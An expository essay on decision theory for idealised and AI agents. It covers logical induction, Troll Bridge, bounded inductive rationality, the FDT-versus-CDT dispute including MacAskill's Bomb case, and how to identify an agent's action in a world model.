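Exploration can be disastrous if some action does irreversible harm, since the agent will eventually try it. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring, as in the earlier example of the security guard who steals only as an experiment. Garrabrant describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has exactly the same beliefs as the agent. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the predictor's probability that it will take the $5, and it explores each action on 1% of days.

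| What the agent usually does | Payoff on days it takes the $5 | Payoff on days it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $5 | $104 | $109 |
| Take the $10 | $6 | $11 |

The predictor can't tell which days are for exploration, so its forecast is the same whether the agent explores or not. Taking the $10 therefore always seems to pay $5 more. The agent learns to take it and ends up with about $11 a day, when it could have had about $104.

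This agent follows EDT but makes the choice one would expect from CDT, because it already knows the prediction and its action gives it no further evidence. Eells gave the same explanation in the 1980s. Garrabrant argues that, for the same reason, such an agent will learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

### Ignoring what one has already computed

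Garrabrant's other obstacle arises when an agent would do better not to use something it has worked out. Suppose the agent calculates a digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then takes a $5 or a $10 bill. If the digit is 1, the agent also receives $100, provided that a powerful predictor, which doesn't know the digit, thinks the agent would have taken the $5 if the digit had been 0.

| Policy | Payoff on 0 | Payoff on 1 | Average |
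|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

When the digit is 0, the agent has nothing to gain from the prediction, so it takes the $10. When the digit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if the digit had been 0. It therefore always takes the $10 and averages $10. Before calculating the digit, it would have wanted to commit to the better policy. Garrabrant compares this to poker and to keeping secrets, where people do well to act the same way whether or not they have something to hide.

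UDT handles such cases by using the agent's starting beliefs to choose a policy. A Bayesian agent can do this because it forms its current beliefs by updating its starting beliefs on observations, so it can set the observations aside and return to where it started. A logical inductor has no comparable starting point, because its early prices are crude guesses and its later prices don't follow from them by Bayesian updating.

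Demski proposed a workaround in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent first runs its logical inductor for a short time and uses the resulting prices to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for longer and uses the policy to turn the later prices into an action.

Counterfactual mugging can use a remote binary digit of π in place of the coin. At the early stage, the agent gives each value of the digit a probability of about 50%, so paying $100 looks like the best policy. It then pays even if it has since worked out that the digit has the losing value.

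The method also helps in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Such an agent can simulate the predictor and find out what is in the opaque box, so an ordinary EDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent chooses its policy early enough, the predictor can run that early stage too and respond to the chosen policy, so the agent does best by choosing to one-box.

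The agent has to choose its policy late enough for its prices to make sense but before it learns the fact it needs to ignore, and it is hard to decide when that is. Demski gives the example of a creator who will run an agent only if it will plant flowers, which lowers the agent's utility. With policy selection, the agent plants them only if it chooses its policy before it has inferred that it exists. Demski called the method a "dirty trick" and had no general rule for the timing.

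An agent that wishes it had committed itself earlier also has a reason to rewrite its own program. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) examine when agents keep their properties over time instead of replacing them. Earlier work on this question studied agents that must prove their actions acceptable, for which Löb's theorem was an obstacle. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

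### Troll Bridge

Policy selection doesn't solve Troll Bridge, a problem that Sam Eisenstat devised and Demski explains in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the purely logical version, the troll does this only if the agent's proof system is inconsistent. The system is ordinary arithmetic, so the bridge is almost certainly safe.

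The agent searches for proofs of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and wades if it finds no reason to cross. Let D be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that D is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing gives 10 or 0.
3. That proof and the proof of D together imply that the agent doesn't cross. But it does cross, and the proof system can confirm this by tracing the program. The system is therefore inconsistent.
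4. So the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. This means that if D is provable, D is true. The proof system can follow steps 1 to 4 itself, so it proves □D → D.
6. By Löb's theorem, it proves D.
7. The agent finds this proof, also proves that wading gives 0, and wades.

An agent that acts only on proofs could hardly decide to cross, because a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Demski is troubled by the reasoning behind the refusal. The agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain of disaster, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

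Demski shows that an agent can become certain that crossing gives −10 even if it reasons with probabilities. The agent respects logic, meaning that it gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, but it also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll now blows up the bridge only when that rule makes the agent cross. If the agent had proved that crossing gives −10, the chicken rule would be its only reason to cross, so the troll would blow up the bridge, making the statement true. Löb's theorem applies again, so the agent can prove that crossing gives −10 and gives that statement probability 1.

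The size of the risk makes no difference. Suppose the agent would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion and thinks there is a 99% chance that it would cross for a good reason. Crossing should then be worth about 9.9, but the agent still wades.

Demski extends the result to an agent that uses logical induction and explores, with a troll that also punishes exploration. He reports, without giving the full proof, that such an agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, but eventually finds the Löbian proof and refuses to cross from then on. Policy selection only delays this. As long as the early stage gets longer from one problem to the next, it eventually becomes long enough for the agent to find the proof.

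A reader replied that the agent's reasoning seems sane, since an agent that claims to have proved its own consistency really would be inconsistent. Demski answered that a chess player considering a move shouldn't reason that she would have to be mad to make it and would therefore play badly afterwards. She has to work out the move's consequences before she can tell whether it is mad.

Troll Bridge resembles the smoking lesion problem. A hidden fault would both make the agent cross and cause the explosion, so the agent treats crossing as a symptom of the fault. But Demski's objection to the usual smoking lesion problem does not apply to Troll Bridge, because an EDT agent reaches the unwelcome conclusion by studying its own program rather than by surveying other people.

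The chicken rule makes this argument possible, but removing the rule would bring back the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Eisenstat's example was originally directed against a proposal to use proof lengths to decide what would follow from an untaken action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents it without a troll, as a program that pays 5 for every action except one, which pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't.

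### Counterfactuals as beliefs to be learned

By 2021 Demski thought that researchers had been wrong to look for a single correct way to evaluate untaken actions. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he compares the problem to probability theory, which became its own subject once people stopped asking which probabilities were objectively right and asked only which sets of probabilities were coherent. An agent could likewise have beliefs about what would happen if it took each action, and theorists could look for the rules those beliefs must obey.

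One rule is that when an agent takes an action, its belief about that action must match what happens. Demski argues for a stricter rule, that an agent's counterfactual expectations must equal its conditional expectations, which EDT uses. He claims he can construct a Dutch book against any agent that violates this rule. Eisenstat had preferred looser rules, under which two-boxing in Newcomb's problem could be rational, but came to accept Demski's argument.

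Demski argues that the two kinds of expectation should be equal in practice but not by definition. If the agent simply calculated one from the other, it would fail Troll Bridge. Suppose instead that the agent has learned that crossing is worth 10, and holds this as a separate belief that a proof about crossing doesn't automatically overturn. Even if it had proved "crossing gives −10", it might still cross because of its learned belief, so we can't conclude that only a fault could make it cross. The Löbian argument therefore fails, and the agent never finds the proof. Its conditional expectation for crossing also stays at 10, so the two expectations agree.

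It is hard to see how the agent would learn the right beliefs. Demski considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the small box always holds $1, and the large box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. One trader bets that the choice doesn't affect the contents of the large box, which is the causal view. Another bets that the contents will match the choice.

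| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal view | $5 | $6 |
| Contents match the choice | $10 | $1 |

The agent takes one box and gets $10, which seems to support the trader who bet that the contents would match. A defender of the causal view can reply that the $10 was already there, so taking both boxes would have given $11. The agent will never find out whether that is true. If the market already favours the causal view, the price for "both boxes" moves towards $11, and the trader who bet on $1 probably loses money permanently.

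Refundable bets would avoid this, since the market would cancel all bets about taking both boxes. But the price of an ordinary conditional bet has to agree with any proof that the action leads to a particular result, which brings back Troll Bridge. Demski wanted a bet that the market refunds when the agent doesn't take the action, but whose price doesn't have to agree with such proofs. He had not yet constructed one, so his proposal was a research plan rather than a decision theory.

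### Testing whatever promises more

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) refers only to rewards that the agent receives, so it avoids the question of what reward an untaken action would have brought. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems, with rewards between 0 and 1. In each problem, it chooses an option and estimates that option's reward. It has a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.

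A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The total of (reward − promise) over those tests must fall without limit.

The agent may therefore go on rejecting a more attractive promise only if it has tried the recommendation and the rewards keep falling short.

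This is enough to solve the repeated five-and-ten problem. Let $10 be a reward of 1 and $5 a reward of 0.5, and consider the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1". The agent gets the expected reward every time it tests this hypothesis, so the hypothesis's total stays at 0 and the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate has to be 1. By the no-overestimation condition, its average reward must then approach 1, so it has to take the $10 in nearly every round. The agent can't hold a false belief about the $10 forever, because it has to test the more optimistic hypothesis.

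The same argument gives a general theorem. If one option gives at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount, then the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. A related theorem covers rewards that are too hard to predict. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed reward and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π. If the agent can't predict the digits, it learns to take the fixed reward when that reward exceeds 0.5 and the digit otherwise.

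Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each gets a small allowance that eventually lets it bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the allowances can't cause lasting overestimation. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, always recommend a different option with a promised reward of 1, and never be tested.

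The auction is a general method for building an agent, so a designer doesn't have to search for the best program, as they would under bounded optimality. But the agent is sure to behave sensibly only in the long run.

### Newcomb's problem and games under the theory

In a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent learns to take one box because the hypothesis "take one box and expect the million" is always right, while "take both and expect $1,001,000" fails every test. Oesterheld and colleagues note that their agents generally choose as EDT recommends in simple problems of this kind. This won't persuade a two-boxer, since the tests show only which choices correlate with high rewards. The theorem also requires one-boxing to earn the million whenever the agent does it, including during tests. If the predictor can't foresee the tests, the problem with forced exploration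 could return.

The theory also gives an answer where logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the rewards would know which option it would choose, and would then prefer the other. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5, because it gets nothing whenever it tries the other option.

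Many learning algorithms instead aim to minimise regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the reward the best option would have given. An agent can do this even in the problem above if it can randomise in a way its environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to require randomness, and they give an example where minimising regret reduces the agent's reward. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes option A. Option A gives a reward of 1/4 + *p*/2, and option B gives *p*/4 more. An agent that always takes A gets 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because B would have given 1, while an agent that always takes B has no regret but gets only 1/4.

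They prove that in games, two of these agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both can stay silent nearly all the time. This doesn't depend on the threat of later punishment, since each agent tries to maximise only its current reward.

The result shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. The proof sets up the two agents together, so that whenever one tests a hypothesis, the other makes the move that is worst for that hypothesis. A hypothesis that recommends confessing and predicts going free is therefore tested only when the partner also confesses, and it fails. Two agents built by different companies would not be set up together in this way. The theorem guarantees only that each agent does at least as well in the long run as it could by playing safe.

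All these guarantees depend on the agent having many chances to learn. In a forum post on standards of rationality, Jesse Clifton and a co-author object that long-run criteria such as logical induction offer little help with the decisions they care about most. People deciding how to handle an advanced AI system can't try one strategy after another, may not recover from a catastrophe, and often can't observe the outcomes that matter to them. The objection also applies to bounded inductive rationality, because the auction satisfies both of that criterion's conditions on any series of problems, including one where an early test leaves every later reward at zero.

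## The dispute over what a decision theory is for, from 2017

Oesterheld and colleagues judge an agent by the rewards it collects. Yudkowsky and Soares did the same when they argued for FDT in 2017, but they persuaded few academic decision theorists. Schwarz reports in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the journal he was refereeing for rejected their paper because it still had serious problems after a round of revisions. One complaint was that nobody had defined FDT's logical counterfactuals. But much of the argument that followed was about what a decision theory is for, which people could dispute even if FDT were fully formalized.

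### Judging a choice and building a chooser

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill uses chess to explain how a criterion of rightness differs from a decision procedure. Checkmate is the standard for who has won, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly and would do better following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing and still advise people to follow simple rules like "almost never lie".

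Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who finds CDT fairly plausible, applied this distinction to CDT in a long online discussion. Someone can accept CDT as a criterion without wanting machines to follow it as a procedure, because building a machine is also an act with effects.

This is why a programmer who accepts CDT will write a one-boxing program if Newcomb's predictor has not yet examined it. When the program later leaves $1,000 behind, it acts irrationally by the causal criterion, but she was still right to write it that way.

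Garfinkel concluded that people who design AI systems could mostly ignore the academic dispute, since the rival criteria usually favour the same designs, but he became less sure of this during the discussion. A builder who makes both twins in a prisoner's dilemma should make them cooperate whichever theory she accepts. But if she makes only one, and a rival company has already finished a very similar machine, then under CDT she should make hers defect, because her design can't affect the rival's. Under EDT she might make it cooperate, if she takes her own decision as evidence of what the rival's engineers decided.

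MacAskill thought Yudkowsky and Soares had left it unclear whether FDT was supposed to assess acts, agents or procedures. He preferred to apply the causal test separately to each, which he calls global CDT. On this view, defecting against a twin can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. These verdicts are compatible because one is about the act and the other is about the agent.

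### A theory that advises its followers to abandon it

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, rejected this compromise. He thought the standards for a good decision should be the same for a brain and an AI system, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator, even though they add in different ways. He said that MIRI's researchers were also mainly interested in the criterion. They chose the name "functional" because the theory concerns which output an agent gives in each situation, regardless of the steps it takes to produce that output.

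Bensinger placed this work in an older philosophical tradition that ties rationality to success. David Gauthier, for example, argued in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any alternative.

He also denied that MIRI studied decision theory to install one in a machine, or to stop someone from installing CDT. He took the strange advice that CDT and EDT give in some problems as a sign that researchers had misunderstood something basic about decisions, and hoped that correcting the mistake would help them understand reasoning in general. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, gsastry, suggested that MIRI's researchers might think of an ideal reasoner as something like a Carnot engine, an idealized heat engine. Nobody can build one, but engineers use it to work out the limits of engines they can build.

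Bensinger objected to CDT mainly because an agent that follows it and can rewrite its own program has a causal reason to replace it with something else. Researchers call the replacement "son-of-CDT".

Suppose a program follows CDT until Monday, when it gets a chance to rewrite itself. It expects to play the twin prisoner's dilemma from the FDT paper against a copy, and what it should write depends on when the developer makes the copy:

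- **On Tuesday.** The copy will contain whatever the program writes on Monday. If the program writes a rule to cooperate with this copy, it causes both of them to cooperate, and each gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.
- **On Sunday.** Nothing the program writes on Monday can change a copy that already exists. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever the copy does, so the program should write a rule to defect. The copy reasons in the same way, and each gets $1,000.

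Similarly, the new program takes one box if the predictor examined it after Monday, and both boxes if the predictor relied on an earlier version. Bensinger considered this cut-off arbitrary, because the program resembles Sunday's copy about as closely as Tuesday's. The cut-off can also be expensive. A blackmailer who studied the original program on Sunday can still extract money from the new one, because Monday's rewrite can't change what he learned.

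Garfinkel doubted part of this account. Bensinger had imagined a woman who adopts son-of-CDT when she turns 20 and later has to decide whether to vote. He said she would coordinate with friends whose thinking converged with hers in the summer after her birthday, but ignore any resemblance that dated from the summer before. Garfinkel replied that she would ignore both kinds of resemblance, because changing her own rule doesn't cause her friends to vote differently.

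Garfinkel seems right about the voters, but Tuesday's copy is a different case because it inherits the new rule. The relevant difference is whether the rule influences the other agent, and the date matters only because the rule can't affect the past. Son-of-CDT is therefore less arbitrary than Bensinger made it sound, though it still does badly against Sunday's copy.

A forum post from July 2026, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, points out that people hardly ever face this problem, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter. It is less clear that an AI system would rarely face it, since its developer may keep every earlier version.

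Garfinkel agreed that CDT's failure to endorse itself counts somewhat against it as a criterion, but he noted that moral philosophers usually treat this kind of failure as weak evidence. Many think people who constantly calculate wellbeing produce less of it, yet few conclude from this that utilitarianism is false. Bensinger thought the problem was worse for CDT than for utilitarianism, because a utilitarian who adopts simple rules is still pursuing utilitarian ends, whereas a CDT agent has to replace its rule for choosing altogether.

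Garfinkel gave more weight to another principle, that it isn't rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. CDT satisfies this principle and UDT doesn't.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known argument against FDT relies on a similar principle. The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to predict her choice, then put a bomb in Left if the prediction was Right, and left it empty otherwise. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. The predictor left a note explaining that the prediction was Right, so the bomb is in Left.

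Under CDT and EDT the woman should pay the $100, since she can see the bomb. Under FDT she should compare policies for responding to what she sees:

| Policy | If the predictor is right | If the predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | She pays nothing | She burns to death |
| Take Right | She pays $100 | She pays $100 |

Left is the better policy unless burning to death is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as losing $100. For almost any finite utilities, FDT therefore recommends taking Left, even though the agent can see the bomb.

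MacAskill thinks this is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. He argues that any plausible decision theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring about should choose the act with the best result. He says a version for near-certainty would do just as well, in reply to the possible objection that nobody should be completely certain of such things.

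But Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out some choices that look much more reasonable. The hitchhiker who has reached the city knows that paying the driver will leave her $1,000 poorer, so by this principle she shouldn't pay, and a driver who can predict this will leave her in the desert. A MIRI employee gave the example of a bet on a fair coin. The agent receives $2 if it wins and owes $1 if it loses, but it can refuse to pay. The other bettor is a good predictor, and he pays out only if he expects the agent would have paid after losing. An agent that always pays when it loses gains 50 cents per bet on average. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs refuses to pay when it loses, because it then knows exactly what paying will cost, so the predictor never pays it when it wins.

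Demski replied that MacAskill had picked out the one case in 10²⁴ in which FDT's policy goes wrong. He compared an FDT agent facing the bomb to a gambler who made a good bet, at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, and was unlucky enough to lose. FDT weighs outcomes by the probabilities they had before the agent read the note, while CDT and EDT use only what the agent believes after reading it. Garfinkel granted that it seemed relevant how rarely UDT recommends an act that is sure to make things worse, but he wasn't sure this changed his view much.

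No criterion can both avoid such acts and always endorse itself. Another participant in the discussion compared this to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. Garfinkel thought there might be no single correct criterion of rightness either, but he found it more natural to keep looking for one and give up the demand that it endorse itself.

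The July 2026 post proposes a compromise in which FDT is a theory of which choices an agent should commit to in advance, and decision theory is a theory of which choices are rational. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent should, if it can, commit never to pay a blackmailer who makes threats only when he predicts they will work. The post suggests making one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Someone who makes this commitment takes Left, and can admit that doing so is irrational when the time comes.

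The compromise makes FDT's advice easier to understand, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. A CDT agent has a causal reason to commit only before the predictor acts. Anyone who says that an agent that didn't commit in time should act as if it had is relying on the principle that MacAskill rejects.

### Putting an agent into a problem

Demski's reply relied on a general rule that nobody should state a decision problem without explaining how agents would get into the situation it describes. In the Bomb case, the explanation is that a predictor examines each agent, fills the boxes and rarely makes mistakes. This gives a probability for every outcome, and Demski says we should compare agents by how well they do on average under those probabilities.

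Demski's *coherent care* (2026) turns the rule into a definition. A decision procedure takes an agent's beliefs and options and returns an action. A decision problem takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world and a utility. These can depend on what the procedure would do in several situations, including ones that never come about, but not on the procedure's code.

He illustrates this with a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent sees both boxes before it chooses. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Anyone can work out what happens for any procedure. An agent whose procedure would take both full boxes finds the large one empty and gets only the small amount, while one whose procedure would leave the small box gets the large amount.

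The smoking lesion fails this test, because if every agent in it follows CDT, they all smoke, so smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion. Demski calls a problem "calibrated" for a procedure if the beliefs it gives the procedure match what happens when agents use that procedure. He thinks it unfair to misinform an agent about its situation and then blame it for choosing badly.

Lewis had already resisted a requirement of this kind, because he wanted decision theory to help people who don't fully know themselves. Demski attributes the disagreement to different purposes. An adviser has to work with people as they are, while a designer has no reason to build in false beliefs. This answer is less satisfying for a trained system, which can have false beliefs about itself even if its developers didn't want it to. Demski accepts that real agents can be badly mistaken and treats calibration as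 a stand-in for a better theory of what agents can learn.

Calibration also has more than one reasonable definition. Under one, an agent that sees the bomb should believe that the bomb is real, even if the predictor is only imagining the scene. This definition favours UDT when combined with Demski's rule of judging procedures by their average results. Under the other, the agent's beliefs must be accurate across all the occasions when it holds them, including those inside a simulation.

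Suppose MacAskill's predictor shows the note to every simulated agent. Real agents disposed to take Left see the note only once in 10²⁴ cases, so an agent with that disposition who sees it should be almost certain that it is a simulation. If it cares only about what happens to the real agent, it should take Left even under CDT, because taking Left causes the predictor to leave the Left box empty. An agent disposed to take Right should think it is equally likely to be real or simulated, since the real agent nearly always sees the note too. Under CDT it should take Right, because an even chance of burning to death is far worse than losing $100. CDT therefore supports whichever disposition the agent already has. MacAskill's case avoids this result only if the woman knows that she isn't the simulation.

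UDT has a weakness of its own in this framework. A decision problem gives the procedure its current beliefs but not the beliefs it started with. UDT needs starting beliefs, so the designer has to put them into the procedure, as *coherent care* acknowledges. EDT needs only current beliefs, and CDT needs those plus some causal information.

Demski also gives a reason to reject global CDT. An agent normally consists of many decisions that serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another. Under global CDT, the hitchhiker should want to be someone who pays, but then shouldn't pay. Demski allows that an agent that cares only about the world it actually lives in could reasonably refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. He says he hasn't fully worked out this part of the theory.

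In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant traces the dispute to a difference in how people think of themselves. He says MIRI's researchers tend to think "I am an algorithm", while most decision theorists think of an agent as a physical object. An algorithm can run in several places at once, so someone who thinks of themselves as one will consider what happens everywhere it runs.

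### Using decision theory to explain and predict

People also use decision theory to predict and explain decisions. *Decision Theory and Rationality* (Buchak, 2009) reviews a book by José Luis Bermúdez about whether a theory used to guide and assess decisions can also predict and explain them.

In *The End of Decision Theory*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson thinks that the purpose of decision theory is explanation. On his view, the theory describes how an idealised decider would choose, which helps explain real behaviour when the differences between real and ideal deciders are small enough to ignore. He doesn't think people should imitate the ideal, because much of what an ideal decider does makes sense only for someone with its abilities. For instance, a logically omniscient agent would never pay for a calculator, but a human accountant needs one to do the job.

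Weatherson's view makes it an empirical question whether decision theory applies to a particular AI system. Some researchers have tried to settle the question in advance, at least for very advanced systems. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines an argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across many kinds of thinking, will act as if it maximises expected utility. The argument goes as follows:

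1. If an agent's preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it certain to lose.
2. Developers will put great effort into making AGI competent, so it won't be open to such trades.
3. It will therefore satisfy the axioms, and any agent that satisfies them acts as if it maximises expected utility.

A typical victim of such trades pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. It then has an apple again but has lost three pence.

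Bales rejects the first step because nobody has found such a series of trades for the continuity axiom. An agent might break this axiom by regarding some outcome as so terrible that no reduction in its probability makes the risk acceptable. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of the outcome, and would pay the same to avoid a 0.01% chance. This preference may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. An FDT agent that regarded burning to death this way could also take Right in the Bomb case.

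Bales doubts the second step because successful organisations often have exploitable preferences. Suppose a company board of three decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are circular, like those of the fruit trader, but companies still use majority votes. In practice, people exploit one another through lies, force or better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against these. Exact maximisation also takes too much computation when an agent describes the world in detail. Bales thinks the drawbacks of complete immunity probably outweigh the benefits, though this is a judgement and he measures neither.

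His last objection is that the conclusion would be almost uninformative even if it were true. The fruit trader also maximises expected utility if it wants a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. An observer who may choose any utility function can find one that fits any behaviour. The conclusion is informative only if we have independent reasons to restrict what the system could want.

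Bales is left with the weaker claim that competitive pressure will push AGI towards maximising expected utility, especially in common situations and those where others are likely to exploit it. He recommends using several models of an AI system instead of relying on one. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) similarly suggests that an analyst who doesn't know someone's utility function can compare the behaviour to expect under a few plausible candidates.

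Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, also doubts that great ability guarantees good decisions in every situation. He suggests that even a system more intelligent than people could have a lasting weakness in how it makes decisions that does little harm in ordinary situations. Such a system could be very successful and still choose badly in rare situations that an adversary sets up.

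Casper's argument relies on a survey of decision theory dilemmas, which makes it plausible that such weaknesses could exist but doesn't show how common they would be. What counts as a weakness also depends on the standard. Casper judges a theory by whether an agent would want to commit to it in advance, so he treats two-boxing as a failure. A causal decision theorist would say that the two-boxing agent chose correctly and that the predictor rewards irrationality.

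### Four standards for a faithful application

Someone who says that an AI system "applies" CDT might mean that it makes the choices CDT recommends, that it performs CDT's calculations, that a designer who accepts CDT would approve of it, or that CDT predicts its behaviour. A program can meet some of these standards without meeting the others.

Imagine three programs that want only money. A predictor will examine each finished program before filling Newcomb's boxes.

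| Standard | Always calculates causal expected utility | Looks up CDT's answers in a stored list | Calculates causal expected utility, but takes one box in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes CDT's choices | Yes | Yes, for problems on the list | Not in Newcomb's problem |
| Performs CDT's calculation | Yes | No | Not in Newcomb's problem |
| A designer who accepts CDT would choose it | No | No | Yes |
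| CDT predicts its behaviour | Yes | Yes, for problems on the list | Not in Newcomb's problem |

A designer who accepts CDT would reject the program that follows CDT most strictly. She would instead choose a program that departs from CDT in Newcomb's problem, which made the theory famous.

**Matching a decision theory's verdicts** is the natural standard for anyone who treats the theory as a criterion of rightness. It allows a stored list or a set of simple rules to pass, as Joyce's account of expected utility does. To apply it, an observer has to know the system's beliefs and goals, and can't simply choose ones that make the behaviour fit. Agreement on a thousand test problems is also limited evidence about the next one, especially if a system can have weaknesses of the kind Casper describes.

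**Matching internal steps.** A system that really performs CDT's calculation should keep following CDT in unfamiliar problems, provided it represents them correctly. But performing the calculation can make a system worse at its job, as Russell and Subramanian showed with their mail sorter. Similarly, Garrabrant partly holds that an updateless form of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner, but warns that a real agent that pretends to be ideal can cause a catastrophe.

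It can also be hard to establish which steps a system performs. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It does the same sums as the ordinary one if people there read the minus sign as "positive", but gives the negative of every answer if they read it as we do. MacAskill concludes that no physical fact determines which algorithm it runs. That is a problem for this standard and for FDT, which requires a fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm.

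**Approval by the designer's theory** seems the best standard for someone deciding what to build, since it counts everything the design will cause, including how predictors respond to it. But whether the theory approves a design depends on when the predictor examines it. If the predictor had examined an earlier version and would not look again, a designer who accepts CDT would have no reason to add the one-boxing exception. The standard also reveals little about which theory a finished system follows, because designers who accept CDT, EDT and UDT could all choose the same program.

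A system that can rewrite itself is in the designer's position, so it matters whether it would approve of its own design. Demski and colleagues study this question because they want safety properties to survive such rewrites. A CDT agent would disapprove of its own design whenever it expects to meet predictors that will examine its new program.

**Predictive success.** This standard tolerates some error. CDT predicts a program well even if the program randomly departs from CDT's verdicts on 2% of its choices. It is the standard that fits Weatherson's view, and it doesn't assume that the system chooses rationally. However, EDT, CDT and FDT all predict the same behaviour in most ordinary tasks. A system could behave as CDT predicts in every delivery it schedules and every invoice it pays without giving an observer any evidence about which of the three theories describes it best. To find out,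 the observer would have to give it a problem like Newcomb's.

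## Finding the agent and its action in a model of the world, from 2017

An observer who gives an AI system Newcomb's problem has to decide which events count as the system's choice. The story makes this easy because it mentions an agent and lists two options. A physical description of the same scene would list currents in a processor, the motion of a robot arm and the positions of two boxes, but it would not mark any of these as the agent's action.

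### Which events are "my action"?

In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld argued that EDT and CDT both need this missing information. Suppose an agent's hypotheses are complete descriptions of physical worlds. To learn from an observation, the agent has to rule out the worlds in which it doesn't make that observation. To compare actions, it then has to find itself in each remaining world and identify which action it takes there.

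In one of his examples, an agent starts with five equally probable worlds. Two contain no agents, and a third contains no agent that sees what this one sees. Ruling these out leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. If the agent in one of them does A and the agent in the other does B, doing A is evidence of being in the first world. Under EDT, the agent should take the action that is evidence of being in the better world.

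This calculation depends on recognising an agent in a description of the world's particles. A world of only rocks clearly contains no agent, but nobody has a general rule for harder cases.

The choice of rule can change what the agent should do. For example, one program might run on two machines, each controlling a button. Pressing the button on machine 1 is worth 1 to the program, and pressing the button on machine 2 is worth −50. Both machines receive the same input, so either both press or neither does. The table shows how much the agent expects to gain by pressing.

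| What counts as "my action" | Gain under CDT | Gain under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| What machine 1 does | 1 | −49 |
| What one machine does, with an even chance of either | −24.5 | −49 |
| What both machines do | −49 | −49 |

Under CDT, an agent that identifies itself with machine 1 treats machine 2's behaviour as fixed and should press, but an agent that thinks it may be machine 2 should refrain. Under EDT, the agent should refrain in every case, because one machine pressing is evidence that the other does too.

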